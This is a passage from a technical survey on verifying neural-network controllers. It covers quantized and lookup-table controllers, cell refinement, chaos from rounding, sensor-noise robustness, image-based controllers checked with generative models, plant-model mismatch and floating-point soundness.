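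The docking task uses the same physics and speed limit as the benchmark that no tool could prove in the annual competition. Kresse and colleagues proved safety from a larger starting region and until docking, which took more than 850 steps instead of the benchmark's 40. They did this only for their own controllers, and the competition's network remains unproved. One of their controllers was safe in only 76 per cent of simulated runs from the starting region. Repairing it required changing 3,309 cells, about 0.0005 per cent of the total, but this nearly doubled the number of lookup tables in the circuit.

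Another docking controller passed verification without any changes, but it broke the speed limit in about 4 per cent of simulated runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock. Most of that circle lies outside the region covered by the proof.

The car among obstacles had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs. If the runs are independent, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The verifier found a box that touched the unsafe set at the third step, and ReachECO had to change the steering in only 39 cells before the verifier could prove the controller safe. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the repairs removed rare real collisions or only false alarms from the over-approximation.

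### Choosing cells before knowing where precision matters

One drawback of grouping states before training is that the engineer fixes the cells before anyone knows where the controller needs precision. If the car has to steer left in some of a cell's states and right in others, training can't produce a safe constant action for that cell. ReachECO can't help if every run has to pass through the cell, because it changes actions but never splits cells.

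Jin and colleagues answer this objection with a loop that splits cells where verification fails. This can greatly reduce the number of cells. Suppose a controller with four inputs needs 100 intervals per input in one small region and ten elsewhere. A uniform fine grid has 100⁴ = 100 million cells. A coarse grid has 10⁴ = 10,000, and if the small region fits into one of them, splitting that cell gives about 20,000 in total.

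Refinement reduces the number of cells less if the critical states form a boundary across the whole space, such as the line between braking in time and braking too late. In four dimensions, a flat boundary passes through about 1,000 of the coarse cells. Splitting each of them into 10,000 gives 10 million cells, a tenth as many as in the uniform grid. Refinement therefore works best when the critical states are confined to a few small regions. The properties that the engineer wrote down also determine where refinement happens, so it won't add precision where the controller is safe but drives badly.

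Linear rules reduce the problem in another way, by letting the action vary within a cell, though they still can't produce a sharp change of direction there. Combining local splitting with ReachECO's local repairs looks natural, since a new boundary would leave the actions elsewhere unchanged. Retraining after each split could change those actions too.

### How many dimensions the methods can handle

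Training on cells works with many inputs because the abstraction layer needs only two neurons per variable, regardless of the number of cells. Proving the closed loop safe is much harder. Tian and colleagues verified constant-action controllers with up to six state variables and warn that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Their 12-variable result relied on a single cell.

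ReachECO's tasks have two to four variables. Its backward searches need a lot of computation when preventing a failure requires a change many steps earlier. For cruise control with starting gaps up to 100 metres, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead. Trying 11 different actions at each step was then infeasible without the exact losing set, so the program tried only full braking. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge. The humanoid robot walks about as well with its 376-input lookup-table controller as with an ordinary network, but nobody has used these methods to prove that the closed loop is safe.

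## Failures from rounding, noisy sensors and high-dimensional inputs

Rounded controllers have some problems that smaller cells and better training don't solve. Rounding can keep a plant from coming to rest, and a small sensor error can put a reading in the wrong cell. With camera input, there are far too many possible images to enumerate. A controller with a correct proof can also fail in practice if the real machine or its computer differs from the one assumed in the proof.

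### Controllers that never bring the plant to rest

Suppose a plant doubles its state at every step and then adds the command, so that x′ = 2x + u. The controller u = −2x brings any state to 0 in one step. If the controller reads only q(x), the state rounded to the nearest whole number, the loop becomes

x′ = 2x − 2q(x) = 2(x − q(x)).

Rounding changes x by at most 0.5, so from the first step on, the state lies between −1 and 1, but it usually doesn't settle. From 0.3 it moves to 0.6, −0.8, 0.4, 0.8, −0.4, −0.8 and back to 0.4, then repeats the last four values forever. Apart from the whole-number part, this is the doubling map from the section on exact equivalence. A run from an irrational number never repeats, and a tiny difference between two starting states doubles at each step until the runs are unrelated.

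Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, found the same chaotic behaviour in unstable linear plants whenever ordinary linear feedback acts on rounded measurements. No other control strategy can bring every trajectory to zero either. For the doubling plant, a counting argument shows why, provided that zero lies inside a cell and not on its edge:

1. Two starting states that pass through the same sequence of cells receive the same commands. Their difference doubles at every step, so at most one of them can converge to zero.
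2. A run that converges must eventually stay in the cell around zero. Its sequence is therefore a finite list of cells followed by that one cell forever.
3. There are only as many such sequences as there are whole numbers, but there are far more starting states than that. Almost every start therefore fails to converge.

Giving the controller a memory doesn't help, because it would still remember the same cells for both states.

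Safety can still be proved despite this loss. Suppose every state beyond ±3 is dangerous. The cells around −1, 0 and 1 each have the image [−1, 1], so a model with these three cells, all linked to one another, is enough to prove that the loop stays safe forever. If the controller rounds to multiples of s instead of whole numbers, the state stays within s of zero, so an engineer who needs it within 0.1 can round to tenths. Control engineers call this weaker property *practical stability*. Picasso and Bicchi, in *Stabilization of LTI Systems with Quantized State–Quantized Input Static Feedback*, construct controllers that achieve it when both the state and the command take fixed, rounded values. These controllers steer the plant into a region around its resting point and keep it there.

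*Quantized feedback stabilization of linear systems* proposes achieving true convergence by changing the rounding step while the controller runs. The controller first "zooms out" by enlarging the step until it can measure the state, then "zooms in" by shrinking it. In the example, once x is within 1 of zero, rounding to halves brings it within 0.5, rounding to quarters brings it within 0.25, and so on. Each stage needs only five representatives. If the controller divides the state by the current step before running the network and multiplies the command by it afterwards, the network receives the same five inputs at every stage, so enumeration stays finite. This rescaling relies on the plant being linear, since a nonlinear plant may behave differently at different scales.

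Another option is to make cells smaller towards zero. *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information* proves that, for a linear plant with a single command, the coarsest rounding that still stabilises the plant (in a standard sense) is logarithmic, meaning that each cell's width is proportional to its distance from zero. For the doubling plant, one cell can cover all states from 1 to 2. The command −2.5 sends 1 to −0.5 and 2 to 1.5, and brings every state in the cell at least a quarter closer to zero. If cells double in width, 20 on each side of zero cover all distances from 0.001 to 1,000, whereas a uniform grid of width 0.001 needs two million cells in total. A finite set of cells still has a smallest one, and inside it the state again only stays close to zero.

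The linear rules that Tian and colleagues learned for each cell avoid the problem because the controller applies them to the exact state, but the controller then no longer has finitely many inputs.

### Readings that fall in the wrong cell

Suppose a car rounds the gap ahead to the nearest metre, and its network brakes at 50 metres but not at 51. At a true gap of 50.4 metres, which rounds to 50, the car should brake. If the sensor reads 20 centimetres too high, the reading of 50.6 rounds to 51 and the car doesn't brake. A proof that assumes exact readings also assumes that the car brakes at this gap, so it doesn't cover the real car. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors in their ACAS Xu proof and acknowledge that a real system would have to tolerate noise.

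The verifier avoids this failure by following the command of every cell that the reading could fall in. With an error of at most 0.2 metres, gaps from 49.7 to 50.3 always round to 50. Gaps from 50.3 to 50.5 may also round to 51, and those from 49.5 to 49.7 may also round to 49, so the verifier follows two commands in each of these ranges. Similarly, a backward search has to keep a state if the network returns the required advisory for at least one cell that the state's reading could fall in.

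In this example, 40 per cent of gaps have two possible commands. With five inputs and the same relative error in each, about 92 per cent of states could produce readings in more than one cell, and a state near a corner could produce readings in 32. Smaller cells make this worse because the strips keep their width. Sensor accuracy therefore sets a practical lower limit on cell size.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify controllers that act on state estimates with bounded error. For each state on a grid, their program computes the smallest safety margin that these errors could cause. A starting state is safe if this margin is positive. In one test, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline,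 and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command.

Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated test images and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. For an aircraft starting on the centreline, the proof of safety over 20 seconds succeeded with bounds covering up to 99.68 per cent of the errors. At 99.7 per cent, the worst case took the aircraft off the runway, but changing the steering gains made it safe again. Each calculation took at most two seconds.

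The proof doesn't apply when an error exceeds the bound. If the aircraft took one image per second and each image had an independent 0.32 per cent chance of a larger error, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error. Most of those runs might still end safely.

In a second test, Lin and colleagues used such a calculation to guide the design. A rover drives at night, and its position error grows by 0.1 metres in each direction for every second its headlights are off. They computed how long it can safely drive in the dark from each state and switched the lights on only when necessary. They also tested a conventional version of the controller by simulating 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

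If accuracy varies during a run, a fixed error bound that covers the worst case is too cautious the rest of the time. Many robots use a Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements into an estimate and computes how uncertain that estimate is. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes both the estimate and its uncertainty in the state, and enlarges the danger zone as the uncertainty grows. It uses the result in a safety filter, which overrides the normal controller when the robot gets too close to danger. The table shows how many simulated runs ended in a collision.

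| Task | Estimate treated as exact | Fixed margin | Margin that follows the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a pursuer | 24 to 30% | 4 to 11% | 0.1 to 2.5% |
| Quadrotor passing an obstacle | 71% | 0 to 0.2% | 0% |
| Car driving away from a position beacon | 61% | 0 to 0.15% | 0% |

In the pursuit task, 25 to 31 per cent of runs without a filter ended in a collision, and a filter that treated the estimate as exact did hardly better. A large enough fixed margin also prevented all collisions in the other two tasks, but it made the filter intervene more than necessary. For the car, the filter acted in 49 per cent of control steps with the fixed margin, compared with 29 per cent with the adaptive margin.

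The guarantee is weaker than the table might suggest. At any single moment, the true position has at least a 98.9 per cent chance of being outside the danger zone, if the errors follow a normal distribution with the spread that the Kalman filter computes. If the outcomes at 50 moments were independent, 43 per cent of runs could include a failure. Paudel and Borquez leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work. Their theorem also assumes that the exact set of unsafe states is known, but the experiments used a neural network's approximation of it.

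### Cameras and other high-dimensional sensors

A grey image of 16 by 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁶¹⁶. Rounding every pixel to black or white still leaves about 10⁷⁷. Rounding pixels also separates images that should be grouped together. Images of the same runway at noon and at dusk round to different values, although the aircraft should steer the same way in both.

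Nearly all of these possible images are noise that no camera would record. A verifier therefore needs a description of the images that can occur in each state, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* notes that there is no established mathematical method for producing one.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a network that generates images. They trained it as part of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator for a taxiing aircraft takes the aircraft's position across the runway, its heading, and two inputs that represent remaining variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Feeding the generated images directly into the controller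 combines the generator and controller into a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

An ordinary verifier can handle a network with so few inputs. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the two state variables into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and linked the cells as in the forward method for collision avoidance. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

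The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The distance from each training image to the closest generated image indicates how well the generated images represent the real ones. Computing it revealed that one version of the generator drew almost no centreline dashes on the runway, so a proof using that version would have left out many ordinary views. However, this measure can't detect conditions missing from the training images, which all came from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator.

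*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses an image generator whose extra inputs, unlike a GAN's, are physical quantities such as the lighting. Each has a stated range, so a proof covers a definite set of conditions. The generator also reproduced unseen images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

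In their main test, a car has to stop before an obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. The state consists of distance and speed, and they divided the state space into 10,000 cells. Both grey versions in the table use an existing GAN as the camera, and the colour version uses the new generator.

| Version | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
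| Grey images, best earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but three of the undecided colour cells had not yet been analysed. There were many failures, but some were unavoidable. Full braking slows the car by about 7.9 metres per second squared, so in roughly a third of the starting range the car is too close and too fast for any controller to stop it.

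The colour result applies to a simpler perception network than the benchmark's. The simpler network's distance estimates are off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for the original, but the original takes far longer to verify. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on images from a driving simulator, and they point out that there is no formal guarantee that it models a real camera accurately.

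The alternative is to leave images out of the proof. The engineer writes a *contract* that requires the perception network to estimate the state to within a stated error bound. A verifier then proves the rest of the loop safe for every error within that bound, as Lin and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. The estimate has only a few variables, so input rounding becomes practical again. A car could round its estimated distance and speed, and the verifier could check every cell the estimate might fall in.

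Both approaches rest on assumptions that recorded images can refute but can't prove for every real scene. With a generator, the engineer assumes that it can produce every image the controller will receive, or at least one that leads to the same command. With a contract, the engineer assumes that the perception error never exceeds the bound. The contract is easier to test, because the engineer only has to compare estimates with true states and can repeat this on new roads and in new weather. But a contract with a single bound for all states is more pessimistic, because the proof has to allow for the largest error even where the network is accurate.

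### Plants that differ from their equations

A safety proof applies only to the plant equations it uses. A proof that assumes the dry road from the first section, where full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, doesn't cover a wet road, where the figure is only 6.

The usual response is to replace exact values with ranges. If the model allows any deceleration from 6 to 8, the proof covers both roads. This makes the reachable set larger, because a car braking from 20 metres per second may now stop anywhere between 25 and 33 metres away. Paudel and Borquez similarly let the wind push their quadrotor in the most harmful direction, up to a fixed strength. Ranges make the assumption weaker but don't remove it. Julian and Kochenderfer state that their collision avoidance proofs hold only if the real aircraft stay within the assumed limits. Similarly, a patch of ice would take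 the car outside the range from 6 to 8, and the braking proof would no longer apply.

### Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place.

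Such small errors can hide a failure completely. With exact arithmetic, the loop x′ = 2(x − q(x)) cycles forever when started from 0.3. In a 64-bit simulation, it reaches exactly 0 after 55 steps and stays there, so the rounded controller appears to work. This happens because the computer stores 0.3 as a binary fraction with 54 digits after the point, and each step removes one until none are left.

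Verification results can be wrong for similar reasons. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that ignoring floating-point error makes verifiers unreliable in practice, and presented inputs that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved. Many later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), this isn't enough, because these verifiers bound the network's exact output, while the vehicle acts on the output its own computer produces. That output can depend on the precision, hardware, software and even the number of inputs the computer processes at once.

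Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on networks they had built to expose the problem, and none was reliable for every such setting. In an ordinary controller, rounding errors should matter mainly where two scores are almost equal or a property holds by a very small margin. Research continues on proofs for the arithmetic that computers actually use, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

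One solution is to make the vehicle's arithmetic predictable. If its computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier that uses that order and the same rounding rules gives valid bounds. Integer arithmetic is even simpler, because the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a sum exceeds the available range. Kresse and Lampert's lookup-table controllers have this advantage because they only look up bits and count them.

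Enumerating the inputs on the target hardware avoids the problem for the network only if the outputs are repeatable. Jia and Rinard obtained their fast times by running the inputs in large batches, whereas an aircraft in flight runs them one at a time. Szász and colleagues found that batch size alone can change a network's output, so the check needs the same batch size, software and hardware as the vehicle. The rounding step can also put a reading extremely close to a cell boundary in the neighbouring cell. This has the same effect as a tiny sensor error, so checking the neighbouring cell covers it.

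In a closed loop, enumeration removes only some of the arithmetic errors. Bak and Tran point out that their search avoids the numerical problems of network verifiers because it only runs the networks. But the search also uses linear programming to compute sets of plant states, and standard software for that rounds its results too. Enumeration can't replace the linear programming. It also can't detect errors in the plant equations, which can only be found by taking measurements on the real machine.
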